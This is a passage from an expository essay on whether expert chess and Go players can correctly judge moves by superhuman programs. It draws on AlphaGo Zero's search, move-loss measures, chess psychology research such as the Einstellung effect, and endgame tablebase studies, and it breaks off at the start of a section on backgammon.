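# Do expert players recognise correct moves by superhuman game programs?

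## What it means to judge a move by a stronger player

Computer programs now play chess, Go, backgammon and poker better than any human. In chess, the turning point came in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) dates definitive superhuman play in chess to 2005. Go followed in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. A program counts as superhuman if it beats the best human players on even terms, but winning games does not show that any particular move was right.

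Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. *Depth of Satisficing* (2015), a post on a computer science blog, gives ratings above 3200 for the best engines (programs that evaluate positions and recommend moves) and 2850 for the then world champion, Magnus Carlsen. A player with a 350-point lead should score about 88% of the points over a long match.

Strong players often comment on these programs' moves and sometimes call one a mistake, even though the programs play better than they do. A player who could reliably find the best move unaided would be as strong as the program, so it is fair to question these judgments. They are probably still informative, because checking a solution is often easier than finding it. For example, a chess player who would never have found a forced win can follow it once someone shows it. But a program plays its move without showing the reasons for it, which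 lie mostly in continuations that neither side ever plays.

### What a move decides in chess and Go

In chess, players take turns moving one piece at a time, and a player wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that it cannot escape. The game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and the margin of victory doesn't count. Players keep a rough count of material in pawns, with a knight worth about three. A move may change that count or something harder to measure, such as the safety of a king or the squares a bishop can reach. Players also give up material on purpose, and whether such a sacrifice is sound can depend on the position ten moves later.

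In Go, players take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19×19 grid. Stones never move, but a player can capture enemy stones by surrounding them. The side that controls more of the board at the end wins. White usually receives 7.5 extra points for moving second, and the half point prevents draws. A player has roughly 250 possible moves per turn, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). An early move may claim a corner or put pressure on a group that nobody will attack for another hundred moves. Go has no equivalent to counting pieces in chess, so experts rely heavily on shape and experience to judge a position.

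### How a program chooses

The textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces the basic design of game programs to Alan Turing in the early 1950s. A search works through possible continuations, and an evaluation assigns a number to the positions the search reaches. Deep Blue worked this way. Programs in the AlphaGo family add a policy, which assigns each legal move a probability before any search.

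Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the version that DeepMind published in 2017, AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from games against itself. A single neural network takes in the board and returns both a policy and an evaluation, the latter an estimate of who will win. The search then runs many simulations. Each one starts from the current position and follows, at every step, the move with the highest value of

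$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1+N(a)}$$

where $P(a)$ is the policy's probability for move $a$, $N(a)$ is the number of simulations that have tried it so far, $Q(a)$ is the average evaluation of the positions it has led to, and $c$ is a constant. While the counts are small, the policy dominates. As they grow, the second term shrinks and the average evaluation takes over. When the simulations run out, the program at its strongest setting plays the move with the most visits.

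Take an invented chess position with three sensible moves. Move A wins a pawn, and the policy strongly favours it. A few moves later, however, the opponent can trap the piece that took the pawn, so the positions beyond A turn out worse than they looked. With $c$ set to 1, and with the average evaluations (as win probabilities) held at the values shown, the formula shares out the simulations like this:

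| Move | Policy | Average evaluation | Visits after 100 simulations | Visits after 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (takes the pawn) | 60% | 0.44 | 34 | 174 |
| B (quiet defence) | 25% | 0.57 | 60 | 1,393 |
| C | 15% | 0.40 | 6 | 33 |

The program plays B, which the policy had rated less than half as likely as A. During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds.

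Search makes a program much stronger. Silver and colleagues' network was rated 3,055 when it played its policy's first choice without search, and 5,185 with search. Search also makes a program's moves less like people's. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a chess network called Maia to predict human moves, and adding even a little search reduced its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. An onlooker's first impression is closer to the policy than to the move chosen after search, and the reasons for B lie in variations that are never played.

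### Giving up points on purpose

Most Go programs of this type learn from a reward that depends only on whether they win, not on the margin. Suppose one move gives a 95% chance of winning by 10.5 points, and another gives a 99% chance of winning by half a point. The program plays the second, which looks like a ten-point loss to a spectator counting territory.

The familiar explanation that the program gives up points for safety covers only some of the cases. Late in a won game, several moves may all win with near certainty. The program then rates them equally, even if one keeps more points, so it can give up points without making the win any safer. *Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) explains that all winning final positions are equivalent to such a program, so it plays endgame moves that are plainly suboptimal by score.

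The same researchers also trained a program to maximise its score instead, using a small 9×9 board. One of them, a strong amateur, beat it in 14 games out of 15. In balanced positions it kept trying to enlarge its lead when a narrow win was available, and lost. This suggests how such a program tends to play, but it does not settle whether score is a bad target, because the training had stalled early and the program was weak compared with its rivals anyway. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes how KataGo, an earlier program, combines the two targets. KataGo counts a win as +1 and a loss as −1 and adds a smaller term for the margin (with a weight of 0.5 at first, then 0.4), partly because people who use it to analyse their games want to know about points.

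So an expert who objects to a slack endgame move can be right about the points and wrong about the game.

### Move loss

To say how bad a move is, one needs a scale. Move loss is the value of the best available move minus the value of the move played:

$$\text{loss}(m) = V(\text{best}) - V(m)$$

*Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017), a blog post on modelling chess players, uses the same subtraction. An analyst runs an engine on the position, takes the value of its best move, and subtracts the value of the position after the move the player made.

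Chess engines traditionally score positions in pawns, and an advantage of 1.5 pawns is commonly called decisive, according to *A Chess Firewall at Zero* (2016). But a half-pawn drop in score may lose the game from a level position and make no difference when the player is a queen ahead. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg therefore convert engine scores into win probabilities, based on how often players on the site Lichess won from positions with each score. They label a move a blunder if it lowers the player's chance of winning by 10 percentage points or more. In the example above, the policy's favourite move, A, lowers it by 13 points and is therefore a blunder.

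If the program under examination also supplies the values used to judge moves, its own choice will come out as best, or very nearly, more or less by construction. Finding out whether the expert or the program was right requires a standard that relies on neither of them, such as the tablebases that record perfect play for chess endings with few pieces.

### Predicting, being surprised, approving, explaining

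Discussions of machine moves tend to run together several different things that a judge can do.

Predicting a move means naming it in advance. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an encyclopedia article on reasoning about smarter agents, argues that nobody weaker than Deep Blue could do this consistently, because anyone who could would play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. A weaker observer can still be almost certain that the program will win while being very unsure where it will move.

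A move is surprising when the observer had given it a low probability, as with AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol. A thought experiment on Arbital shows that how you should judge such a move depends on who played it. Suppose you assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and a second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. Your forecast for the next move is the same for both players. If RandomBlue plays an unlikely move, that is good news for its opponent, because the move is probably as bad as it looks. The same move from Deep Blue is bad news for its opponent, because Deep Blue presumably ranked it above the moves you expected.

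Approving of a move means judging that it loses nothing, or close to nothing, in value. This is different from predicting the move. A professional may correctly predict a move that she considers bad because she has seen the program play it before. Skill at predicting moves and skill at judging positions can also differ in networks. Silver and colleagues compared the self-taught network with one of the same design that they had trained to imitate human players. The imitator predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught network estimated who would win those professionals' games with less error (a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207).

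Explaining a move is harder to define. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), a survey of 84 groups of chess studies, treats explanation as a separate stage from generating candidate moves, searching, evaluating and choosing. It points out that a plausible explanation may be incorrect, or may have no connection with the process that produced the move. This warning is mainly about language models, but it seems to apply equally to a human commentator who finds a reason for B after the fact, when the program's only basis for the move was 1,393 visits. An expert can also be right to approve of a move without being able to say why.

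### Four possible outcomes

Even if surprise at a stronger player's move should raise a weaker judge's opinion of it, the possible outcomes of a verdict show why the judge should sometimes object.

| | Expert accepts | Expert objects |
|---|---|---|
| **Move is right** | correct acceptance | mistaken objection |
| **Move is wrong** | missed error | correct objection |

An expert who accepts every move never makes a mistaken objection but misses every error. Whether that is a good record depends on how often the program errs and how serious its errors are. Suppose a program plays 1,000 moves, of which 20 are wrong, and an expert objects to half of the wrong moves and 5% of the right ones. She makes 10 correct objections and 49 mistaken ones, so about five in six of her objections are mistaken. Her verdicts are right 94% of the time, compared with 98% if she had accepted every move, but she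 catches ten errors she would otherwise have missed.

These numbers are made up, but whenever errors are rare, even a discerning judge will mostly be wrong when objecting to a move. Stories about experts who scoffed at a move that proved brilliant are therefore weak evidence of whether those experts can find real errors. Assessing that also requires looking at the moves they accepted.

### Why disagreement proves little

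It is tempting to take a shortcut and count how often the program and the experts choose the same move. *A ceiling for human expertise*, a blog post, does this with AlphaGo Zero. Its network gave its highest probability to the professional's move in only about half of positions; the program plays far above the human peak; so top humans must play suboptimal moves at least half the time. The post goes on to suggest that experts in messier fields do no better. (Its author conceded in the comments that the argument treats a game as a set of independent moves.)

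The smaller version of the network did predict 49.0% of the professionals' moves, and the larger one 51.3%. But these figures are for the policy without search, which is rated 3,055, not for the player rated 5,185. Even a network that Silver and colleagues trained to imitate people predicted only 54.3% of the moves in the same games, so most of the mismatch is probably due to the difficulty of guessing which reasonable move a person will pick. People also find this difficult. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) reports that a member of the team, a 6-dan player (a very strong amateur), correctly predicted 52% of moves, give or take 6, in games from an online Go server. The team's network predicted 55%, and in 94% of positions the move played was among its top ten.

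Chess looks much the same. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that the traditional engine Stockfish matched the moves of ordinary online players 33 to 41% of the time, depending on how deep it searched, and that Leela, a program built on AlphaZero's design, matched them 46% of the time at most. More tellingly, the strongest versions of the two engines they tested agreed with each other 47% of the time, so if disagreement proved error, at least one of two very strong engines would be wrong in most positions.

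The inference fails because several moves can be equally good. Under perfect play a chess position has only three possible values (won, drawn or lost), so all moves that keep a won position won are equally good. Two flawless players might face a game in which a quarter of positions have a single best move and the rest have three equally good ones. If each player picks at random among the best moves, they will on average match in every position of the first kind and a third of the others, or 50% overall, though neither makes a mistake. An engine's display can obscure such ties, because the "best move" it shows is the one listed first among moves of equal value. *Four Data Science Curveballs*, a set of slides on chess data, therefore distinguishes how often a player chose the engine's first-listed move from how often the player chose that move or one of equal value.

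AlphaGo Master, a close relative of AlphaGo Zero, beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017, so the professionals were certainly losing ground somewhere. We can use move loss, but not matching rates, to tell whether they lost it gradually over a hundred moves or all at once in two or three, provided that the values come from a source both sides have reason to trust.

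## How experts judge a move at first sight and after analysis

When a grandmaster sees a program play a move she would never have considered, she forms an opinion of it within seconds, which is her first-sight judgement. If she then works through the continuations, with or without an engine, she reaches an analysed judgement, which may be quite different. For about eighty years, psychologists have studied how strong players think, mostly in chess. But they have nearly always asked players to choose a move rather than judge someone else's, so their results are only indirect evidence of how experts judge machine moves.

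Choosing a move involves roughly four steps. A player recognises familiar patterns in the position, thinks of a few candidate moves, reads ahead from them, and evaluates the positions she reaches. She can miss or reject a correct but unfamiliar move at any of these steps.

### Recognising patterns

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move in an unfamiliar position. The best players turned to the promising moves much sooner than weaker experts, though they did not look much further ahead or examine many more moves. As Gobet recounts in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, de Groot thought that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. Skilled players could also reproduce a position almost perfectly after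 a brief look.

When Gobet later repeated the thinking-aloud experiment, masters differed from weak players in more ways than de Groot had found, and some of the differences supported theories that stress search. The claim that masters calculate no better than anyone else is therefore too strong. But memory for positions does seem to matter from early on. PsyPost's *Pattern recognition drives early chess skill development* reports that among novice players at a university, the ability to reconstruct real positions best predicted rating, explaining 35% of the differences in it.

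William Chase and Herbert Simon proposed in 1973 that players remember small groups of pieces as single units, or chunks, and that recognising these chunks brings moves to mind. Gobet and Simon (1996) added templates, which are larger remembered structures with slots for the details that vary. In Gobet's computer model of this process, with 150,000 chunks in memory, which is meant to approximate a grandmaster, 62% of candidate moves come from templates, 23% from chunks and 15% from general rules of thumb. If these figures are even roughly right for people, players will seldom think of a move that resembles nothing in memory.

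Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), argue that the quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Chess easily meets the first condition. The second is doubtful for the kinds of move people don't play, because a player who always dismisses such a move at first sight never finds out that it would have worked.

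### A few candidates

Most players consider very few moves. In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) tested 92 players from the German Chess Association's mailing list on four positions. Players had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to enter further candidates, and then four minutes to calculate and make a final choice. They came up with 2.2 moves on average. In each position, the group chose 11 to 19 different moves as best, so a typical player did not consider most of the moves that others thought best.

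The experiment belongs to a line of research on how people generate options, which in chess includes a 1995 study by Gary Klein and colleagues. One idea in this research is that experienced people do well to take the first option they think of. Medvegy and colleagues, in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022), found support for this idea among 34 players, some of them grandmasters. The players' first move was better than their second, and their second was better than their third. Raab and colleagues repeated the study with weaker players and found no clear difference in quality between the first move and later ones. These players chose their first move in the end only 37% of the time. Raab and colleagues suggest that first ideas become reliably better than later ones only at higher levels of skill.

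### How a familiar solution blocks a better one

In 1942 Abraham Luchins showed that practice with one method can keep people from seeing a better one. He gave people puzzles about measuring water with jugs, and the same long method solved the first five. Over 80% then used this method on two more puzzles that had a much shorter solution. When he gave them a puzzle that only the short method could solve, 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who had skipped the first five puzzles. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set.

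Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *Inflexibility of Experts* (2008), looked for the same effect in strong chess players. They showed players a position with two ways to force checkmate and asked them to find the shortest win, with no time limit. Smothered mate, a well-known queen sacrifice, took five moves, and a less familiar mate took three. In a second version of the position, they moved one bishop so that only the three-move mate worked.

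| Players (average rating) | Found the three-move mate when smothered mate also worked | Found it when smothered mate did not work |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters (2554) | 100% | not tested |
| International masters (2443) | 50% | 100% |
| Masters (2305) | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters (2129) | 0% | 100% |
| Class A (1895) | not tested | 63% |
| Class B (1677) | not tested | 13% |
| Class C (1506) | not tested | 0% |

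When the familiar smothered mate was available, international masters did about as well as class A players did without it, and masters did about as well as class B players. The distraction lowered their performance by the equivalent of roughly 600 rating points. Every player saw the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter mate. Those who failed to find one gave up after eight or nine seconds, about as long as the successful players needed, so they were not simply less patient.

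The groups were small, with six grandmasters and six international masters, and the experiment used a single position. A second experiment used other positions and gave players five minutes to find the best move. In the four harder positions, 92% of the grandmasters and international masters found it, compared with 69% of the masters and 35% of the candidate masters. The drop in performance was again about 600 rating points.

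*The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, reports an eye-tracking experiment that explains why players failed to find a better solution. Candidate masters said they were looking for a shorter mate, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the smothered mate, and they spent little time looking at the squares the shorter mate required. Another group saw only the version without the smothered mate. They looked equally at relevant and irrelevant squares at first, then focused on the relevant ones shortly before announcing the solution. The distraction persisted even after the smothered mate was removed. Players who had already failed on the version with the smothered mate took 78 seconds to solve the one without it, against 37 seconds for players who had not seen the earlier version.

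Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found a limit to the effect. They tracked the eye movements of 17 experts and 17 novices. In one position the familiar move was good but not best, and eight players in each group chose it. These players kept looking at the same corner of the board, while the nine experts who found the best move gradually looked away from it. In three other positions the familiar move was a blunder, and no expert chose it. Experts apparently test the familiar idea and reject it if it fails.

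Experts don't always notice that a familiar move fails. In one position in Bilalić and colleagues' second experiment, the familiar move leads to a forced loss. Only 13% of the candidate masters found the right move, compared with 75% of the grandmasters and international masters. The refutation was probably harder to see than those in Sheridan and Reingold's positions.

An observer may be in the same situation when a program plays a strange move instead of a strong, familiar one. The familiar move works, so nothing prompts her to look for its flaws, and her attention stays on the part of the board where it works.

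### Reading ahead

An observer who takes the strange move seriously still has to find the continuations that justify it. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, models how hard this is. He assumes that a player finds the best move in a position with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\Delta_0}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in engine score between the best and second-best moves, in hundredths of a pawn. The constant $\Delta_0$ is the smallest difference that the player can reliably detect. Barthelemy puts it at about 10 for experts, 50 for intermediate players and 100 for beginners. To follow a whole line a player has to find every move in it, including the opponent's, so the probabilities multiply.

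If the best move is better by 0.3 pawns at each of eight successive turns, then according to the formula an expert finds the whole line 68% of the time, an intermediate player 3% and a beginner 1%. If the difference is only 0.1 pawns at each turn, the expert's chance falls to 8%. Barthelemy applied the model to about 9,500 positions from the 2023 World Rapid Championship. For experts, the hardest lines mostly came from positions where neither side was ahead by more than a pawn, which made up about 64% of the positions.

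This calculation doesn't test people, and it probably misleads in two ways. If the best move is only a tenth of a pawn better than the next, missing it does little harm, so a player can depart from the engine's line and still judge the position well. Players can also miss a move that is much better than the alternatives. In another of Bilalić and colleagues' positions, the familiar move wins a rook for a knight, while a queen sacrifice forces checkmate, yet only 42% of the candidate masters found the sacrifice.

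### Considering the right move and rejecting it

The third experiment in *Inflexibility of Experts* comes closest to showing experts mistakenly object to a good move. Bilalić and colleagues recruited twelve specialists in one line of play and showed them three positions from it. In the first, Black's best plan was to push a certain pawn. In the second, a white bishop stood on a different square, and the push no longer worked. All twelve players solved both. In the third, the bishop stood where it had in the second, but a white knight was also on a different square, which made the push good again.

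Four of the five grandmasters found the push in the third position. None of the other seven players did, even with ten minutes. Most players mentioned the push but discarded it because they thought it led to a bad position. The players who succeeded were also dissatisfied with the alternatives, so they went back to the push, examined it more closely and noticed what the other changes meant.

The players who rejected the push evaluated it wrongly. They had good reason to distrust it, since it had just failed in a very similar position, but they didn't check whether that reason still applied. Gobet's account of chess memory suggests that this happens because recognised patterns supply evaluations as well as moves, and players who are confident that a move is bad see less need to analyse it further.

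### How much more time helps

*The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making* (Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues, 2012) compared players' first choices with the moves they settled on after up to five minutes. Stronger players made better first choices, but in complex positions players at every level tended to find better moves with more thought.

Other results are less clear. Medvegy and colleagues found that time pressure did not harm the moves of their strongest players, but each of their three groups had only about ten players. Raab and colleagues conclude that their players' intuitive choices were no worse than their deliberate ones, but their own averages suggest otherwise. The expert rating of the moves rose from 2.32 under time pressure to 2.93 without it, and the average score from the engine Stockfish improved from −1.14 to −0.60.

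Gobet and Simon, in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996), studied matches in which Garry Kasparov played four to eight opponents from a national team at once. He had little time to look ahead on any one board, yet he performed only slightly below his usual rating. Gobet and Simon inferred that recognition matters more than search at this level.

Chabris and Hearst questioned this in 2003, using games by top grandmasters at different speeds. They had an engine count blunders, which they generally defined as moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than the best one. Gobet reports that the players made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games, at about three minutes a move, and 6.85 in rapid games, at less than 30 seconds a move. They made 7.63 in blindfold games, which they played at about the rapid speed without seeing the board. Chabris and Hearst called the decline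 in quality from classical to rapid play substantial. Gobet replied that 36% more blunders was a modest increase when thinking time was cut to less than a sixth.

Either way, a top grandmaster playing quickly makes such a blunder only about once in 150 moves. Her quick verdict on a strange move may be less reliable. Gobet points out that the engine analysis detected little except gross tactical mistakes, whereas top players probably lose more games through an accumulation of small errors. A player short of time can also steer towards positions she understands, but someone judging a program's move cannot.

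### From choosing a move to judging one

An observer who sees a program's move doesn't need to think of it herself, which partly removes the most common failure in these experiments. Bilalić and colleagues happened to collect evidence that a good move seems hard to miss once people have seen it. They showed twelve experts both solutions to the first problem and asked what share of players at each level would find the shorter one. The experts predicted 86% of international masters, 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters, but the true figures were 50%, 18% and 0%. One expert remarked that "No Master would miss" it.

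But these experts had seen the whole solution, and a program shows only its first move. In that problem, the two checkmates begin with the same queen move and differ from the second move on. A candidate master who saw a program play the queen move would probably approve of it, correctly, but for the wrong reason, because they would expect smothered mate. Anyone judging a move still has to find the moves that follow, which can be as unfamiliar as the first.

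Suppose a program gives up a pawn because a quiet rook move six moves later will trap the enemy queen. The observer looks for the usual compensation for a pawn, such as an attack on the king. She finds none and doesn't think of the rook move, so she calls the sacrifice a mistake. She would most likely have been correct if a human had played it.

A few studies asked strong players to grade moves, but only to measure other players' performance. In 1988 Calderwood and colleagues had two grandmasters grade moves from fast and normal games. Chabris and Hearst objected that in the normal games these grades failed to distinguish masters from class B players, who are about 600 rating points weaker. Most moves in any game may be routine and deserve similar grades, but the grades still did not capture what makes masters win.

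Raab and colleagues graded moves using both expert ratings and Stockfish, and the results conflict. Without time pressure, the expert ratings were higher for moves in tactical positions (3.11, against 2.75 in strategic ones), but Stockfish's scores were better in strategic positions (−0.14, against −1.05 in tactical ones). A researcher who relied on the experts would conclude that the players were better at tactics, and one who relied on Stockfish would conclude the opposite. The conflict may be partly because mistakes in tactical positions do a lot of damage, so a few of them lower an average engine score much more than an average rating.

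### What players call brilliant

Chess annotators mark a brilliant move with two exclamation points. For *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024) collected 820 such moves from annotated games on Lichess, along with several thousand moves that users had marked as good or commented on in other ways. They trained a network to tell the brilliant moves from the rest.

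For each move they ran the strong engine Leela and Maia, a network that imitates human players, here those rated about 1900. Each searched between 10 and 100,000 positions. A simple classifier that used only the two engines' final estimates of the chance of winning was right 61% of the time about whether players considered a move brilliant, against 50% for guessing. The best network, which also used the shape of the search and how it changed as the engines searched further, reached 79%. So whether players consider a move brilliant depends on more than its strength.

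Leela tended to rate brilliant moves below other moves after searching only ten positions, and above them after a long search. Maia rated them very low at first and continued to rate them much lower than Leela did. Zaidi and Guerzhoy then set Maia's estimate of each move to the lowest possible value and changed nothing else. The network's brilliance score rose by only about 0.026 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that players admire a move more if a weaker engine underrates it, though this last test measured the network's response, not people's.

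The annotators were ordinary Lichess users, and Zaidi and Guerzhoy note that experts may have different tastes. Many of the annotators had probably seen how the game ended or checked the move with an engine. An annotator with that information can come to admire a move that looked bad at first, much as the Go professional Fan Hui changed his mind about AlphaGo's move 37. The 820 moves include only those whose strength somebody eventually noticed, so they would leave out a strong move that an annotator dismissed at first sight and never revisited.

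## Positions where the right answer is known

Computers have worked out the exact result of every position in a small part of chess, so there a dismissed move can be checked with certainty. For any position in backgammon, a computer can give a less exact answer by playing it out thousands of times and averaging the results. Both methods have overturned beliefs that experts had held for decades, and in one case for more than a century.

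### Building a tablebase

A tablebase lists every position with a given set of pieces and gives the result of each under perfect play. The program that builds one starts from positions where the game is over and works backwards, so it doesn't have to estimate results as an engine does.

A program that builds an endgame tablebase first marks every checkmate position as a loss for the checkmated player. It then goes through the remaining positions repeatedly, applying two rules. The player to move wins if at least one move leads to a position already marked as lost for the opponent. The player to move loses if every move leads to a position already marked as won for the opponent. When a pass marks nothing new, the unmarked positions are draws.

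Here is a small part of the table for king and queen against king. White has the queen, and each square's name gives its column as a letter and its row as a number.

| Step | White king | White queen | Black king | To move | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | c6 | b7 | b8 | Black | checkmate |
| 0 | c6 | d7 | d8 | Black | checkmate |
| 1 | c6 | h7 | b8 | White | wins in 1 (queen to b7) |
| 1 | c6 | h7 | d8 | White | wins in 1 (queen to d7) |
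| 2 | c6 | h7 | c8 | Black | loses (the king can go only to b8 or d8) |
| 3 | c5 | h7 | c8 | White | wins in 2 (king to c6) |

In the last position White could give check with the queen, but the quiet king move is faster because it forces checkmate on the next turn.

If $v$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, always from the point of view of the player to move, the two rules amount to

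$$v(P) = \max_m \bigl(-v(P_m)\bigr)$$

where $P_m$ is the position after move $m$. The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. A move is wrong if $-v(P_m)$ is lower than $v(P)$. No human or engine opinion enters the calculation. A bug could still corrupt the table, so its makers check that each entry agrees with the entries one move away.

A complete table for king and queen against king covers about 40,000 positions. The complete seven-piece tables, which date from 2018, cover about 424 trillion, and complete eight-piece tables would cover about 38 quadrillion. In 2025 the chess site Lichess added a partial eight-piece table. It holds only 1.3% of those positions, but the site estimates that it covers about half of the eight-piece endings people reach in games. A game starts with 32 pieces, so most disputed moves occur with far too many pieces on the board for the tables to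 cover.

### Experts against perfect play

Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, built an early table for king and queen against king and rook. Players regarded this ending as a win for the queen, and it nearly always is. With perfect play, the winner needs at most 31 moves to capture the rook or give checkmate. In 1977 the American grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win it against a computer that defended with Thompson's table. He failed to do so within fifty moves, the point at which a player may claim a draw if there has been no capture or pawn move. He then studied the ending, tried again from another position, and captured the rook on the fiftieth move.

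Browne knew who should win but still struggled to find the moves. Most of his inaccuracies were probably not errors in the strict sense above, since they kept the position won and only failed to bring the win closer. The defence was also unfamiliar. Exact play often puts the rook far from its king, which human defenders avoid because the queen may be able to attack both at once.

Experts were wrong about the ending of two bishops against a knight. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz described a defensive position in which they thought the side with the knight could hold out indefinitely, and later writers accepted that the ending was a draw. Thompson's 1983 table showed that the bishops generally win, although capturing the knight can take 66 moves and checkmate 78. Analysts had not refuted the old verdict in 132 years, but this was poor evidence that it was right, because refuting it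 meant finding a win that could take 66 moves just to capture the knight.

The old verdict is wrong if the fifty-move rule is ignored, but the rule makes it right in some positions. In 1988 the international chess federation, FIDE, allowed 75 moves in this ending and a few others because of the tables' results, but it went back to fifty in 1992. Under the current rule, a player with the knight can draw some positions that the table lists as lost.

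The tables overturned other expert verdicts too. Experts had considered queen and bishop against two rooks a draw, but the queen and bishop win. This invalidated almost all the composed puzzles based on that ending.

John Roycroft, an English composer of endgame puzzles who had founded a magazine on the subject, tried to master the two-bishop ending with the help of Thompson's database. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, and his colleagues studied the attempt, and Roycroft published his own account in 1988. He learned to handle parts of the win but did not master all of it, even though he could look up the correct answer for any position, which people who watch a superhuman program normally can't do. Others might do better, since this was one person and composing puzzles is a different skill from playing games.

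Tablebase moves are hard for experts to understand partly because a tablebase gives results and distances but no reasons. Some six-piece wins take more than 200 moves. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through a few of these and concluded that a grandmaster understands the moves no better than someone who learned chess the day before.

### Measuring ordinary mistakes

Browne and Roycroft were individual experts facing unusually hard endings. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used tablebases to study millions of ordinary decisions. They took positions with at most six pieces from two collections of games. One held about 200 million games from an online server for amateurs, and they mainly used those with three minutes per player. The other held about a million tournament games by the world's strongest players. They dropped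 positions that were already lost, since no further mistake is possible in them, which left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by top players.

Anderson and colleagues counted a move as a blunder if it worsened the result under perfect play, for example by turning a win into a draw. Unlike McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's 10-point threshold, this definition does not depend on engine scores. Anderson and colleagues saw no clear rule for when a difference in engine scores amounts to a human error.

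To measure how dangerous a position is, they divided the number of legal moves that are blunders by the number of all legal moves. They called this share the blunder potential, $\beta$. If 15 of 20 legal moves spoil the result, $\beta$ is 0.75, and a player who moved at random would blunder three times in four. A simple model describes roughly how much better than random people are. It assumes that a player is $c$ times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given blunder, which makes the chance of a blunder

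$$\frac{\beta}{c-(c-1)\beta}$$

The best fit was a $c$ of about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the top players. The formula then gives these rates:

| Share of legal moves that are blunders | Amateurs blunder | Top players blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 6% | 1% |
| 90% | 38% | 8% |

Whether players blundered depended more on the position than on their rating. Among amateurs rated 1200 to 1800, the weakest group blundered less often at any given blunder potential than the strongest group did when the potential was 0.2 higher, even though a player rated 1800 almost always beats one rated 1200. Players rated 2700 blundered more often when 90% of the moves were wrong than players rated 1200 did when 30% were, although these two groups come from different collections.

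Anderson and colleagues also trained a program to predict whether a player would blunder. They balanced the data so that half of the decisions were blunders, which means guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Information available to the program | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Time left on the clock | 53% |
| Ratings of both players | 55% |
| Blunder potential | 73% |
| All measures of difficulty | 75% |
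| Difficulty, ratings and time together | 75% |

Skill still matters despite the low figure for ratings. A player who errs on 4% of moves makes twice as many mistakes over a game as one who errs on 2%, but on any single move both will probably play correctly. Ratings are also more useful when the position is held fixed. For 25 positions that had each produced more than 500 blunders, predictions of the outcome based on ratings alone were correct in 62% of cases, compared with 54% for predictions based on the time left on the clock.

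Players blundered much more often when they had only a few seconds left for the whole game, but above about ten seconds, extra time made little difference. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, even in the same position with the same time remaining, probably because they took longer when they didn't know what to do. Surprisingly, in a few common positions the stronger players blundered more often than the weaker ones. These were winning positions in which the worst possible result was a draw, so the stronger players had no good reason to give the win away deliberately. Anderson and colleagues do not explain the effect.

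An online quiz also tested whether people can tell where others will go wrong. The 720 participants saw pairs of positions, along with the players' ratings and remaining times, and had to say in which one White had blundered. They were right 69% of the time, and the program 79%. The program had an advantage, however, because its most useful clue, the blunder potential, came from a tablebase.

If judging a move resembles choosing one, these results suggest that a judge's reliability depends heavily on the position. A grandmaster's verdict may be trustworthy when most moves are sound and much less so when only one move works. However, a judge without a tablebase often can't tell which kind of position she is judging. Six-piece endings and games at three minutes a side are also an unusual sample of chess, so the balance between skill and difficulty may not hold in other stages of the game.

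### TD-Gammon

Backgammon experts had to revise their play from the first turn of the game. Two players roll dice and race their checkers in opposite directions around a track of 24 spaces. Two or more checkers on the same space block the opponent from landing there. An opponent who lands on a single checker sends it back to the start. A player who removes all their checkers before the opponent has removed any wins double. Experts measure the value of a position in points, the average a player would win from there at a stake of one point.

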